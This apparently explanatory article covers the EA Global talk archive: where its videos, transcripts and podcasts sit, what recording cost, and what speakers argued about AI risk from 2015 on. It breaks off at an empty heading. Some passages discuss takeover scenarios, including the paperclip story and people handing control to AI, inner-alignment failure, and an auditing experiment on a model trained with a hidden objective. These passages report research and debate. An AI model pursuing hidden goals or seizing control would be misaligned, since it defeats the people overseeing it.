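# The EA Global talk archive, 2015 onward

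## What the archive holds and how it was put together

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find out how to help others the most. Their causes include global health, farmed animals, pandemics and the risks of artificial intelligence. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity, has run the movement's main conference series, EA Global (EAG), since 2015. The series began with three conferences in one month, in California, Oxford and Melbourne, and by August 2025 CEA counted 24.

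EAGx conferences serve a more regional audience. On its page for *EAGxBerkeley 2026*, CEA compares the "x" to the one in TEDx because local organisers choose the content, decide whom to admit and produce the event, while CEA contributes money and support. At EA Global, CEA staff handle the content, admissions and production. Both kinds of conference last two or three days and include talks, panels, workshops, fireside chats (on-stage interviews, usually with audience questions) and many private meetings.

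CEA films part of EA Global and posts the videos on YouTube, where they are free to watch. The archive consists of these videos, their transcripts and podcast versions. *Effective Altruism Global*, a topic page on the EA Forum, the movement's online discussion site, lists past speakers including Elon Musk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The archive is therefore worth checking for anyone tracing how ideas about AI risk developed. According to the same page, most EA Global talks end up on video and many have full transcripts. This description fits the years up to 2021 better than the years since.

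### The channels

In November 2015 the recordings of that summer's California conference were on Vimeo under the account Cyperus Media, where people curious about the conference were unlikely to look. Jeff Kaufman, one of the speakers, published an index to them, *EA Global Videos* (2015), and marked several sessions as missing, including the panel with Musk and Bostrom. By May 2016 he could point most of his links to official uploads on YouTube.

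That home was presumably the channel named Effective Altruism Global. Michael Aird's *Where to find EA-related videos* (2020) lists it as having all or most EA Global talks up to 2016, and a second channel, under CEA's own name, as having all or most of them since. Aird added "I think" to both statements, so the split may not be exact. The 2015 Melbourne talks had their own playlist. Recordings of the Australian EAGx conferences were on two other channels, one for the years up to 2019 and one from 2019 on, so in 2020 the whole set was spread across at least four channels.

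CEA's channel seems to have changed its name since. *How to Improve EA's Presence on YouTube* (2026) counts six channels with over ten thousand subscribers that cover a wide range of EA topics. None has CEA's name, but one is called "Effective Altruism". Aird had also found a channel of that name, but it had only two videos, both from 2016. Those two videos are unlikely to have drawn ten thousand subscribers, so the 2026 entry is most likely CEA's channel under a new name.

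The most ambitious attempt to catalogue the videos dates from July 2021. *A spreadsheet with titles and links for over 1900 YouTube EA videos* (2021) took about four hours to compile and write up. The compiler scraped the links in Aird's list, added results from some YouTube searches and removed duplicates. Readers soon found more duplicates, a channel with no EA videos, and a stretch of rows where titles were paired with the wrong links because the compiler had deleted duplicate titles without deleting their links. The compiler then went back to an earlier version and left the remaining duplicates in.

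The figure of 1,900 is a rough count of EA videos of all kinds, including EA Global talks. The sheet is useful for finding a talk, but its total would be a poor denominator for calculating the share of EA Global talks that dealt with AI.

### From stage to YouTube

Whether a session is filmed depends first on the room. In its EA Global guide (2022) for the July 2022 San Francisco conference, one of its largest events, CEA said it would record everything in the Small and Large Theaters and upload it unless a speaker asked otherwise. Sessions in other rooms had no such default. CEA also advised attendees not to feel they had to go to many sessions, since one-to-one meetings were often a better use of the weekend.

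After a conference, someone has to go through the footage and check with the speakers. CEA gave this as the reason for the delay when a Forum user asked about the videos from EAGxVirtual in 2023. Talks from EAGxRotterdam had also been delayed while the local team processed the files and sought permission. Speakers can apparently refuse permission before or after their talk.

Publishing the recordings can take months. *2022 EA conference talks are now live* (Nathan and Darnell, 2023) announced the San Francisco recordings on 18 January 2023, five and a half months after the conference closed. The post also covered London, Washington and four EAGx events, so some of the videos may have gone up earlier without an announcement.

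By then money was tighter, and CEA was looking for savings. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors, had collapsed in November 2022. CEA's *How much do EAGs cost and why* (2023) put the cost of each EA Global in 2022 and 2023 at between $2 million and $3.6 million. Audiovisual suppliers charged $1,000 to rent out one laptop for a week, and about the same per day for each technician. At London in 2023, audiovisual work and recording cost roughly £171,000, or 9% of a budget of just under £2 million. Some of that presumably paid for microphones and screens that the event would have needed even without recording. In reply to a comment, a member of the events team estimated the cost at about $50,000 for each stage recorded, which is a better guide to the cost of the archive itself.

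CEA decided to film fewer sessions with simpler equipment, largely because its uploaded talks had drawn few views. The cut was moderate. Some 2023 conferences had fewer recorded talks than normal, but CEA still recorded over 100 across the year, including some of its first talks in Spanish, from EAGxLatAm in Mexico City.

One commenter on the Forum questioned the saving and proposed that a few people film the other talks on their phones. In what they called a very rough guess, the commenter put the work at about 90 minutes per session and thought five viewers watching twenty minutes each would be enough to justify it. CEA replied that it would be a fair amount of work for a low-quality product that few people would watch. Still, the organisers of EAGxNYC did record their talks on phones. CEA also tried a cheaper approach at Boston in 2023, where it made audio recordings of most talks and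 planned to have many of them written up as Forum posts.

The next year, CEA found cheaper videography services, as it reported in its *Update on EA Global costs and 2024 CEA events team*. Online events offered another way around the problem, because their talks are broadcast anyway. When COVID moved EA Global online in 2020, CEA showed newly recorded talks and question sessions alongside two recordings from earlier years. In November 2024, the organisers of EAGxVirtual streamed more than 30 hours of talks live to anyone, registered or not.

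Recordings of in-person events still appeared after a delay. In the summer of 2025 Robert Harling, who leads the EA Global programme, wrote in a quick take on the Forum that some talks from June's London conference were up and more would follow. Under his longer post, *A reflection on EA Global London* (2025), a reader noted that the London talks had reached YouTube before those from the Bay Area conference earlier that year. The reply was that processing had run late and the Bay Area videos would be up in the next couple of days. They appeared at about that time. Aaron Bergman's podcast *EAG Talks* has two Bay Area talks dated 2 September 2025, both with YouTube links, one by the philosopher Jeff Sebo on which beings matter morally and one by Zoë Sigle on farmed animals.

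CEA scheduled three conferences for 2026, in San Francisco in February, London in May and New York in October. MIT FutureTech (2026), a research group that studies the economics and safety of AI, reported on its team's visit to the London conference. If the New York videos take as long to publish as those from San Francisco in 2022, they will not all be public before spring 2027, and any count of the year's talks made before then will be too low.

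### Transcripts and podcasts

Much of the written part of the archive is on the EA Forum, under CEA's EA Global account. The account dates from December 2018 and listed 383 posts in July 2026. *Hilary Greaves, Peter Singer, David Pearce, & Justin Oakley* (2015), a session on philosophy and effective altruism, is dated 28 August 2015, more than three years before the account existed. Posts on deworming, on Christianity and on the ethics of animals have the same date, down to the minute. CEA evidently back-dated them. A post's date can therefore suggest roughly when a talk took place, but it isn't evidence of when the text was first available.

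Regular posting stopped on 20 March 2021, with a batch of pages that included talks by Toby Ord, Holden Karnofsky and Ezra Klein at an online event called EA Global: Reconnect. CEA posted nothing more on this account until 9 July 2024, when it added a single transcript of a Boston session on US-China relations and what they mean for catastrophic risk. The transcript seems to have come from the plan to write up the Boston audio. If CEA turned more of those recordings into posts, it did not put them on this account.

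Not all of the account's 383 posts include a transcript. Of the twenty newest, six take 13 minutes or more to read, and the other fourteen are one-minute pages, ten of them posted on a single day in November 2020. For example, the account has the full text of Baobao Zhang's talk on what social science can offer AI governance, but only a one-minute page for Tan Zhi Xuan's talk on non-Western philosophy and AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Older posts may include transcripts more often, but some of them are also bare pages. The page for the philosopher William MacAskill's opening talk at the 2015 San Francisco conference has a one-sentence summary, a note that no transcript exists yet, and an invitation to contact CEA about making one.

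CEA also put transcripts on the movement's introductory website, though newcomers to the site see other material before conference talks. As of November 2026, the site's *Resources* page has a selection of 18 videos and links to YouTube for more conference talks. An earlier version opened with TED talks by MacAskill, Julia Galef and Peter Singer.

The audio versions are more plentiful. The EA Forum's entry on *EA Talks* describes it as a podcast, formerly called EARadio, that mostly publishes audio versions of EA videos, particularly EA Global talks. It has 602 episodes, but this total again overstates the number of conference talks. Of the 23 episodes at the top of its list, 16 come from the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre, and only seven from EA Global. Two of those seven are workshops from Washington in 2022, on giving feedback and on executive function, so some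 sessions other than the main talks were recorded there.

Bergman's *EAG Talks*, a separate feed, has episodes from May 2023 onward. Here too, an episode's release date may not be the date of the talk. Bergman released Catherine Low's introduction to EA organisations on 11 November 2023, but Low gave it at EAGxAustralia in 2022.

### What the catalogues leave out

A list of videos is good evidence of which recordings somebody kept but weak evidence of what a conference was about, because the list doesn't show why a session is missing. The speaker may have refused to be recorded, the room may have had no camera, the budget may have covered only some of the stages, or the file may still be waiting to be processed. If people who work at AI companies or in government declined more often than people who run charities, the archive would understate how much of the programme dealt with AI, and nobody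 could tell from the archive alone. The only way to check would be to use each conference's printed or online programme, which lists titles and speakers but not what the speakers said.

Private conversations at the conferences are even harder to access, and there are many of them. Harling thought more than 10,000 meetings probably took place over the London weekend in 2025, compared with dozens of talks, workshops and office hours. CEA's code of conduct forbids attendees from recording one another without permission. Under CEA's 2022 guide, informal conversations were off the record by default for visiting journalists, who had to ask for an interview before quoting anything they overheard.

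## The 2015 panel with Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom

The first EA Global conference, and the largest of the three in 2015, ran from 31 July to 2 August on Google's Quad Campus in Mountain View, California. On 1 August, Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell and Nate Soares held a panel on superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Soares had become executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on technical problems of long-term AI safety, two months earlier, as he told Forum users in *I am Nate Soares, AMA*. Jeff Kaufman's index of the conference videos lists the moderator as Daniel Dewey of the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford.

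Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had come out the year before. According to Conn's *The AI Wars* (2015), few AI researchers worried about safety at the start of 2015, and the book grew more popular during the year. Musk had given $10 million for AI safety research through the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. This was a large sum for such a small field. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) puts the yearly budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each.

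Some of the other panellists had benefited from Musk's gift. Bensinger (2015) reported in MIRI's *July 2015 Newsletter* that the grants programme, which the gift mostly funded, had just awarded MIRI $250,000 over three years. Russell sat on the Future of Life Institute's board and also had a grant from it, according to Krakovna (2015) in *ITIF panel on superintelligence with Russell and Soares*. This doesn't make their arguments wrong, but everyone on stage already funded AI safety work or did it, so attendees who wanted to hear the case against had to look elsewhere on the programme.

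### What the speakers said

MIRI had advertised Musk as the conference's keynote speaker in *Grants and fundraisers* (2015), but Kaufman's index lists him only on the panel. The surviving accounts give little detail about what was said there. *Inc.* magazine headlined its report "Elon Musk: AI Is Going to Happen. Let's Prepare For It", which gives the gist of Musk's position. The *Huffington Post* quoted Russell saying that AI research should be about "building intelligent systems that benefit the human race".

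Russell's remark was a criticism of the field, though it sounds bland. MIRI's *AI and Effective Altruism* (2015) quotes another passage in which Russell wrote that AI researchers had always aimed to improve the quality of a machine's decisions, whatever goal the machine was pursuing. By that standard, a system that gets better at pursuing a harmful goal counts as progress.

Bostrom's contribution is the best documented because people misunderstood it. He said on stage that people had a "low" probability, rather than a medium or high one, of making a difference to AI risk. Several listeners concluded that he thought an AI catastrophe was unlikely. When MIRI asked him afterwards, Bostrom explained that he had meant the chance that any one person in the audience would save the world from such a catastrophe. He compared working on AI risk to volunteering for a presidential campaign, where one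 volunteer almost never decides the result.

Soares's words are the hardest to recover. MIRI's article, published just before the Oxford conference later that month, includes nothing he said on the panel. He presumably defended the institute's position, which the article describes: disaster was likely if AI research continued on its current course, and much less likely if work on alignment became a central part of the field. The best substitute is probably a video from 30 June 2015, when Soares and Russell discussed the same subject at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington. Krakovna lists the other speakers as two AI researchers and the think tank's president.

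The questions that Forum users submitted beforehand have survived, and many were practical. One user asked whether AI safety needed money or researchers more, and therefore whether a technically competent person should earn money to donate or do the research. Another user suggested applying to MIRI and mentioning how much you would donate if it turned you down. Others asked what people without mathematical talent could do, and whether hundreds of universities that used Russell's textbook might add a course on AI safety.

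Some users' questions were less comfortable for the panel, such as why there was so little discussion of regulating, delaying or stopping AI development, and whether humanity was more likely to die out with human-level AI or without it. One user proposed that Musk slow progress in computer hardware by hiring semiconductor researchers to work on batteries and rockets, but noted that higher salaries would soon attract replacements. The same user doubted that AI would take off suddenly once it matched human researchers, since human researchers hadn't caused a sudden takeoff themselves. The moderator had promised only to choose among the questions, and without a recording it is unclear which ones the panel answered.

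### The missing recording

In September 2015, a Forum user named Xerxes asked where to find the video of the panel. Xerxes asked again in October, in the comments on *The Effective Altruism Newsletter and Open Thread* (2015). Kaufman revised his index twice in 2016, but it still listed the panel as "missing".

"Missing" means that Kaufman couldn't find a video, so the panel may still have been filmed. Recordings are easy to overlook. His index has an audio link next to his own name, apparently from 2016, but he didn't add a note to the text of his talk that a recording existed until September 2019. CEA or an attendee may have posted the panel since then under another title, but no such upload has come to light.

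Anyone searching for the 2015 panel is likely to find a different one, from a January 2017 conference at Asilomar in California. Musk, Bostrom and Russell all spoke in that session, which is listed as the Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence* (2017). The physicist Max Tegmark moderated, and the other speakers included Demis Hassabis, Ray Kurzweil and Sam Harris. Soares was on the 2015 panel but not this one, so a video without him is from a different event.

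### A count from the index

Kaufman's index, *EA Global Videos*, lists 31 sessions. Judging by the titles, three dealt with AI or existential risk (the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses its potential). These were the panel, Bostrom's talk "Astronomical Stakes", and a session on how to make a difference to existential risk, with Soares and speakers from three other organisations.

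Kaufman marked nine entries as missing, five of them whole sessions and four of them single talks within a session. Two of the nine, the panel and the session on making a difference, were on AI or existential risk. Two of the three sessions on these subjects therefore had no video, compared with three of the other 28. If the five sessions had gone missing at random, the chance of losing at least two of those three would have been about 6%. That is a little suspicious, but the numbers are tiny, and it's hard to think of a reason to hold back some of the other missing sessions, such as one on career mistakes. The count also relies on titles to identify each entry's subject. One of the missing talks, in a session on biology and technology, was by Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the Future of Humanity Institute, who may well have spoken about existential risk.

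Three sessions out of 31 is about a tenth of the programme. But Dylan Matthews, who covered the conference for the news site Vox, recalled in *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026) that he was taken aback by how dominant AI risk was, and that most of his conversations with attendees were about it. The session count and his recollection can both be true, since the AI panel had the most famous speaker and an index of videos leaves out conversations between sessions.

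### Tiny probabilities

"Astronomical Stakes" does have a recording. The title refers to an argument that Bostrom had already made in print, about how much would be lost if humanity died out early. *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), on the blog Slate Star Codex, reproduces the figures as Matthews gave them. If people learn to travel between solar systems and to run human minds on computers, the future could hold 10^52 lives of a hundred years each. Suppose this estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, which leaves an expected 10^50 lives. Now suppose somebody reduces the risk of extinction by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10^-20. Multiplying the two gives 10^30 lives, far more than have ever been lived. (Bostrom's own sentence gives a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10^20. That looks like a slip, but it makes no difference to the conclusion.)

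Matthews published his report, *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity*, on 10 August 2015. Attendees had told him that even a very small chance of reducing AI risk mattered more than global poverty, because so many future lives were at stake. Matthews objected that this reasoning could justify almost anything. He imagined a wizard who asks for $10 to cast a spell that will prevent human extinction. By their reasoning, you should pay however little you believe the wizard, because the expected number of lives saved is enormous. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's Mugging. Ball (2021) reprinted the passage in *My expected value is bigger than yours*.

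Matthews also complained that the probabilities were invented. A $1,000 gift to MIRI might reduce the risk of extinction by 10^-17, which would make it a brilliant donation, or by 10^-66, which would make it worthless, and he didn't believe anyone could tell which.

Scott Alexander, who wrote Slate Star Codex, replied that nobody should use a number like 10^-66. He worked out the odds that a researcher is sucked up by a tornado, struck by a meteorite and blown up by terrorists in one particular second, while holding a ticket that has just won the lottery for the second time in a row, on the day that Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders tie in a presidential election. The odds were about 10^-65, ten times Matthews's lower figure. This is a good argument against that figure, but it doesn't provide a more accurate estimate.

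Carey (2015), in *A response to Matthews on AI risk*, argued that Matthews had confused being unsure with being sure that the chance is tiny. Matthews had given reasons for doubt, such as whether human-level AI is possible at all, but Carey argued that someone who is really unsure should guess nearer to 50%. He noted that the typical AI researcher put even odds on human-level AI arriving between 2035 and 2050. He also pointed out that nobody calls election volunteers victims of Pascal's Mugging, although Rob Wiblin, another speaker at the conference, estimated a volunteer's chance of swinging a US presidential election at between one in 100,000 and one in 10 million.

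MIRI went further and rejected the argument altogether. It wrote that it would turn to other projects if it thought the risk from AI was very small, and that people who disagreed with it about where AI was heading shouldn't donate to it "just in case".

These replies address the claim that the case for AI safety needs astronomical numbers. MIRI's case didn't rely on them, but some people at the conference were making the bad argument that did, and Carey conceded that this was "a bit awkward". A weaker form of Matthews's point about precision also holds, since a donor can't work out from a high chance of disaster how much a gift to MIRI will reduce it. MIRI compared such gifts to saving part of each month's pay for a child's education, where no single payment matters much but the total does. The problem with this comparison is that donors, unlike parents, can't check how much their contributions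 have added up to.

### Kaufman's case for global poverty

Kaufman had raised this difficulty at the conference, before Matthews's article came out. He had expected to be on a panel, found out two hours beforehand that he was supposed to give a talk, and skipped lunch to write it. The talk, *Why Global Poverty?* (2015), begins by comparing prices. Britain's health service would pay up to about $50,000 for a treatment that gave someone an extra year of healthy life, and the US Environmental Protection Agency was willing to spend up to $9.1 million to save a life. By GiveWell's very rough estimate, deworming tablets in poor countries could provide an extra year of healthy life for about $75, and bednets could save a life for about $2,300.

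He then compared global poverty with the movement's other causes. Some existential risks, like asteroids, are well understood, so governments already fund work on them. AI risk had little funding and few people, which counted in its favour. But Kaufman didn't see how anyone working on it would know whether they were making progress, whereas a charity that hands out bednets can run an experiment to find out. AI researchers could decide that a safe AI needs certain properties, prove theorems about them, and win the respect of mathematicians. Everything would seem to be going well even if they had picked the wrong theorems.

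This was a better objection than the one about the wizard, and nobody who replied to Matthews addressed it. A commenter offered a partial answer in a 2026 Forum discussion of *The AI people have been right a lot*, citing an experiment in which teams of auditors looked for a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. A team that could only query the model failed. Other teams had access to its training data and used interpretability tools to study its internal workings. Experiments like this give researchers a way to find out that a method doesn't work. A sceptic in the same discussion thought the set-up was too artificial to show much about real systems.

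### Poverty, self-interest and the "big tent"

Matthews's other main complaint was that the movement had begun with global poverty but was turning into a way of funding computer science research, because the computer scientists in it had persuaded one another that this was how to save the world. Several attendees had called global poverty a "rounding error" by comparison. He also found the movement very white, very male and full of tech workers, and he worried that it was spending too much effort on its own growth.

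Two people from CEA replied on the Forum. They wrote that effective altruism had always involved choosing between problems as well as charities, and that only a minority had chosen AI. They pointed out that the talk just before the panel was by Jacquelline Fuller, who directed $100 million a year of Google's giving towards education, development and renewable energy. They flatly rejected the "rounding error" remark, but agreed that the movement should become more diverse and less pleased with itself, and described it as a "big tent".

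This was a weak answer to the charge of drift, because a minority can still be growing and the reply included no figures for earlier years. A commenter who favoured poverty work, and had not attended the conference, thought the problem was worse than Matthews had described. The commenter wrote that some people and organisations emphasised poverty in their publicity to attract recruits whom they could then steer towards existential risk.

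Carey replied to the concern about self-interest by saying that people worried about AI would be criticized either way, as ignorant if they weren't computer scientists and as self-serving if they were. He added that Bostrom had started out as a philosopher, and that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, had wanted to build AI before he turned to making it safe. Those histories are some evidence of good faith in two prominent people, but they don't show that a room full of programmers would weigh computer science fairly against malaria.

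Kaufman at least partly agreed with Matthews about growth. He tried to split his efforts equally between building the movement and helping people directly, because he doubted that a movement designed to grow could later switch to helping.

Matthews also objected that if the way to make AI safe was to do more AI research, that research might bring the disaster closer. Carey quickly dismissed this, saying that there was plenty of other work to do, such as forecasting and talking to politicians, and that the aim was for safety research to advance faster than AI's raw abilities.

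In a Forum post of 15 April 2026, Matthews wrote that he had been "extremely, extremely" obviously wrong about AI. At the 2015 conference he had met Chris Olah, Amanda Askell and Buck Shlegeris, who all went on to do influential work on AI, and he had thought such careers were a bad bet. He also wrote that his article was the reason later conferences, unlike the 2015 one, were not on the record for journalists.

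He retracted his dismissal of AI, but that doesn't settle every argument from 2015. Some of the Forum commenters accepted that the AI people had been right about the technology but doubted that their work had made it any safer. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* (2026), the blogger henryaj returned to the objection Carey had brushed aside. Early effective altruists helped invent the training method that turned language models into useful assistants. They also helped work out how predictably the models improve with scale, which made it less risky for companies to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training them. Henryaj admits that this might have happened anyway.

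## What speakers argued about AI safety, governance and forecasting

At EA Global Melbourne in 2015, Niel Bowerman, a physicist and co-founder of CEA, also spoke about the astronomical stakes of human extinction and two possible causes, pandemics and superintelligence. CEA published only a one-sentence summary of the talk. Later speakers on AI said less about the size of the future and more about how things might go wrong and what people could do about it.

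### War and the race to build AI

Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, began his 2017 talk in Boston by discussing war to introduce the stakes. The two world wars account for most war deaths, so studying small wars first because they are the most common might not be the best way to reduce harm. If the pattern extends to wars larger than any so far, most of the expected harm comes from wars that would kill a billion people or more. Dafoe admitted that nobody has data on such wars, so the conclusion depends on extrapolating from smaller ones.

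Dafoe then added future people. A billion people living on Earth for a billion years would come to 10^16 lives, or 10,000 trillion. This estimate is far below Bostrom's 10^52 and doesn't assume space travel or simulated minds, but Matthews's complaint about invented probabilities still applies. Dafoe mentioned cutting the risk of extinction by one part in ten trillion, and conceded that it's hard to know whether your effect is even smaller than that. He told the audience not to take the numbers too seriously.

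Dafoe's more original argument was that aligning an AI might be fairly easy if its developers can test the finished system for long enough, as drug companies test a new medicine, and almost impossible if they can't. Safety would then depend partly on how close their rivals are. He worried about countries as well as companies, and thought an era of "AI nationalism" might be starting, in which governments back national champions. The moderator objected that people have spent thousands of years trying to work out what a good life is, so a couple of years of testing sounded optimistic. Dafoe replied that he had meant only whether one person who knows what they want can build a machine that pursues it. He saw the question of whose wishes the machine should follow as political, and had no answer yet.

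Someone else asked whether a 5% chance of extinction meant that people shouldn't build the technology at all. Dafoe pointed to the benefits, such as a cure for Alzheimer's disease, and said stopping was politically infeasible. Nobody has stopped AI since, so he has been right so far, although such a prediction can help make itself true by discouraging people who might have campaigned for a halt.

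Dafoe's list of talks includes a second one from 2017, "AI Governance", given in London. This is presumably the talk CEA lists as *Preparing for AI risks and opportunities*, about changes to employment, wealth, power and world order. Dafoe went on to found the Centre for the Governance of AI, and by July 2024 he was a director at Google DeepMind, one of the companies in the race he had warned about. He still thought competition was the main force, telling the 80,000 Hours podcast that new technology only opens a door and "it's military economic competition that forces us through".

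### A forecast from 2017

In Boston Dafoe also presented a survey he had helped to run, in which AI researchers estimated when machines would be better than all humans at every task. The researchers disagreed enormously. As a group they gave a 10–20% chance of this happening within 10 or 20 years, and a substantial chance of it taking more than a century. Dafoe thought the 10–20% was about right. He was also willing to say that "big things" would happen with machine intelligence between 2020 or 2025 and 2080. The 5% figure, from the same survey, was the median probability that the long-run result would be extremely bad, up to human extinction.

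Nearly ten years later, machines still don't meet the survey's definition, because people remain better at some tasks. But the definition is so strict that a machine could beat everyone at science and programming and still fail it because it couldn't match a person at some household chore.

So the survey's question was a poor way of asking when AI would start to matter. Dafoe partly recognized this at the time. He showed Ray Kurzweil's chart of how much computing $1,000 buys and added four recent points that roughly fit the trend. But he warned that nobody knew how to convert computing power into intelligence, since machines could be superhuman in some fields long before others. He preferred to watch for "canaries", tasks whose completion would mean that things were about to change quickly. His own range of dates was so wide that it was likely to include the right one, but the early end now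 looks right.

### Companies, governments and the public

In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017), Daniel Dewey divided the subject into misalignment risks, which concern whether AI systems will reliably do what people want, and strategic risks, which concern how governments and other powerful actors will respond to AI. Dewey had moderated the 2015 panel and by 2017 ran the AI programme at the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder.

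Talks on governance mostly dealt with strategic risks, and speakers differed about who should act. *The Role of Existing Institutions in AI Strategy*, an advanced workshop run by Jade Leung and Baum at EA Global in 2018, covered what to expect from powerful national governments and from bodies like the UN. In *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance*, Leung (2019) argued that companies were better placed than governments to solve AI's collective action problems, in which everyone would gain from restraint but each party has a reason to go ahead. She also thought companies had the right incentives to do so for the public good.

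A later commenter on Leung's talk partly agreed, saying that companies could probably help draft standards that legislators might later use, but shouldn't be the ones to decide how the US updates its antitrust law. The commenter also doubted that a company's reasons to behave well would outweigh its other incentives, and didn't think Leung had believed they would. Dafoe's argument about testing strengthens this doubt, because a company that spends an extra year on safety may lose its market to one that doesn't.

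Dafoe's 2017 list of work included surveys of the public and of elites. In her EAGxVirtual 2020 talk, *How social science research can inform AI governance*, the political scientist Baobao Zhang described her research on what people think about AI and automation, and how such work could help governments, technology companies and campaigners make decisions. The podcast version of the talk includes a recommendation for a January 2019 report on American public opinion.

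Speakers returned to great-power rivalry in the Boston session on US-China relations and catastrophic risk, the only transcript on EA Global's Forum account since March 2021. One session is too little evidence that the programme had moved from asking whether the risk is real to asking what governments should do, and Dafoe was already discussing policy in 2017.

### Garfinkel's doubts

In his 2018 EA Global London talk, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Ben Garfinkel questioned the case for working on AI at all. When the transcript went up, some readers took the title for an official statement because the Forum account was then named "Centre for Effective Altruism". CEA added Garfinkel's name to the headline and renamed the account.

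Garfinkel started from an argument he found mostly right: effects on future generations matter most, technology will make their world very different, and AI will probably change it more than other technologies will. He accepted these claims but denied that they give anyone a reason to work on AI. Electricity and the steam engine changed the world too, and it's hard to say what an individual could have done early on to make them turn out better for people today. An Englishman in 1780 who wanted industrialisation to go well would hardly have known where to begin. Garfinkel argued that the case for working on AI depends on leverage, which requires an outcome that could go either way and will then last.

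A commenter on the Forum replied that the steam engine was never going to kill everyone, whereas an AI accident might, and that safety research and efforts to discourage arms races could make such an accident less likely. Another pointed out that, unlike a wheel, which has to be round, AI can be built in many ways, and that switching between them would be difficult, so early choices might persist. The first reply is good if the danger is real, which Garfinkel went on to question.

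Garfinkel considered war first. Competition over AI might destabilise relations between great powers, for example by changing which countries are strongest or by favouring attack over defence. He found this plausible and badly under-researched. Dafoe had predicted in 2017 that a lot of insightful analysis of AI strategy would appear in the coming year, but evidently not enough had. Garfinkel added that even a mid-sized war might make little difference to the very long run, a point he admitted was somewhat callous.

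Decisions about AI might also last for centuries, as the US Constitution has. But apart from the major religions, Garfinkel could think of few choices that had lasted so long, and people at the time could seldom have known which choice was the good one. A questioner suggested that AI is different because people may hand control over to it and be unable to regain it. Garfinkel agreed that this could happen eventually, but he doubted that work done today would have much effect on it if it took, say, a thousand years. That figure was only an illustration, but it seems very long in 2026, when AI agents already write most of the code at leading AI companies.

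Garfinkel spent the most time on accidents. In the standard scenario, a single AI becomes far more capable than every other system, its owner tells it to make as many paperclips as possible, and it takes over the world's resources to do so. Nearly all the published arguments about this risk came from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays, and most were written before the recent rise of deep learning. Many AI researchers who heard a short version of the argument found it implausible, but hardly any had written a detailed reply.

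He also had trouble matching the story to real AI research. A sudden leap by one system might never happen. Researchers usually give a system its goal or feedback before it becomes capable, the reverse of the order in the paperclip story. And machines already learn things that nobody can define precisely, such as how to recognise a face or fly a helicopter, so it wasn't clear why human preferences should be much harder to learn.

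One commenter thought Garfinkel had read the old texts too literally. In those texts, the leap comes from an AI improving itself, so it already has goals while it grows. The paperclip factory illustrates other points, such as that a very intelligent system could have a worthless goal. The discussion then turned to whether it is more dangerous for an AI to receive its goal before or after it becomes highly capable. An AI that is highly capable when it receives its goal may understand what its owner meant, but if something goes wrong, its owners will have had no weaker version to test.

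Four years later, a commenter on the thread said that Anthropic was now doing something like this with Constitutional AI. The company has a chatbot rewrite its own answers to be more ethical, then trains it to answer more like the rewrites. This supports Garfinkel's view on human preferences, since language models can evidently learn a good deal about what people want without a precise definition, but it doesn't show that they will act on what they have learned.

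Despite all this, Garfinkel thought AI was possibly still the most promising area to work in. He guessed that fewer than a hundred people in the world worked on its long-term safety or governance, and he knew of no other cause with a decisive argument for prioritizing it either. You can at least put a lower bound on the risk from nuclear war, because it has almost happened before and he thought it would be difficult to be more than 99% sure that humanity would recover. He couldn't find a similar lower bound for AI.

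Garfinkel worried about "justification drift", in which a community stays interested in AI while its reasons keep changing. When someone asked if he had seen any, he gave himself as an example. He had come to the subject because of accidents and now cared relatively more about instability. He also knew technical researchers who used to fear a sudden leap and now argued that AI was dangerous without one. People can also change their reasons because they have learned something, so a better test would be whether they became less confident when the old reasons failed, but Garfinkel had no evidence on that.

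### How Christiano divided the problem

Paul Christiano's 2019 EA Global talk is an example of the newer kind of argument. Its main slide, which he included in his post *AI alignment landscape*, is a tree that breaks "making AI go well" into smaller and smaller problems. The written version of the talk, "Current work in AI alignment", dates from April 2020, according to the EA Forum's *AI alignment* page.

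Christiano first divided the problem into making AI competent, making it aligned, and coping with its effects on the world. He used "aligned" narrowly, for an AI that is trying to do what its operator wants. An assistant that books the wrong flight because it misunderstood you is aligned in this sense, but not very competent. He thought alignment in this sense might be the least you would want from an AI.

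An aligned system may cost more to build or work less well than an unaligned one, and Christiano calls this difference the "alignment tax". Policymakers and companies can find ways to accept the tax, for instance by agreeing that everyone will do so. Researchers can try to reduce it by improving the kinds of algorithm that are easy to align or by learning to align the kinds that people already use. Christiano works on aligning the kinds already in use, mainly algorithms that learn.

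A learning algorithm can go wrong in two ways. Its designers may train it towards an objective that doesn't capture what they want, which is a failure of "outer alignment". Or the objective may be fine, but the trained system pursues a different one, which is a failure of "inner alignment".

Outer alignment is easier when a human teacher understands the task. The AI can copy the teacher, learn from the teacher's feedback, or work out what the teacher values. It gets much harder when the AI has to do things that no person can do or check. Christiano's main proposal is to build a better teacher. Someone who can't answer a hard question splits it into easier ones and gives those to AI assistants. The designers train a new AI to imitate the combined answer, and copies of that AI become the assistants for the next round. This only works if people can split hard questions into easier ones, and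 nobody knew whether they always could.

In a comment under *AI alignment landscape*, the Alignment Newsletter broadly agreed with the scheme but questioned whether it would suit an AI that relied on deduction instead of learning. That hasn't mattered much so far, because the leading systems all learn. The researchers Andrew Critch and David Krueger raised a more serious objection, arguing that many AI systems could together cause a disaster even if each was aligned with its own user. Rohin Shah, the newsletter's author, has answered that aligning one system with one person is a clear technical problem whose solution would help with the rest, and that governments and courts are better suited to much of what remains.

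### Shah's lower bar

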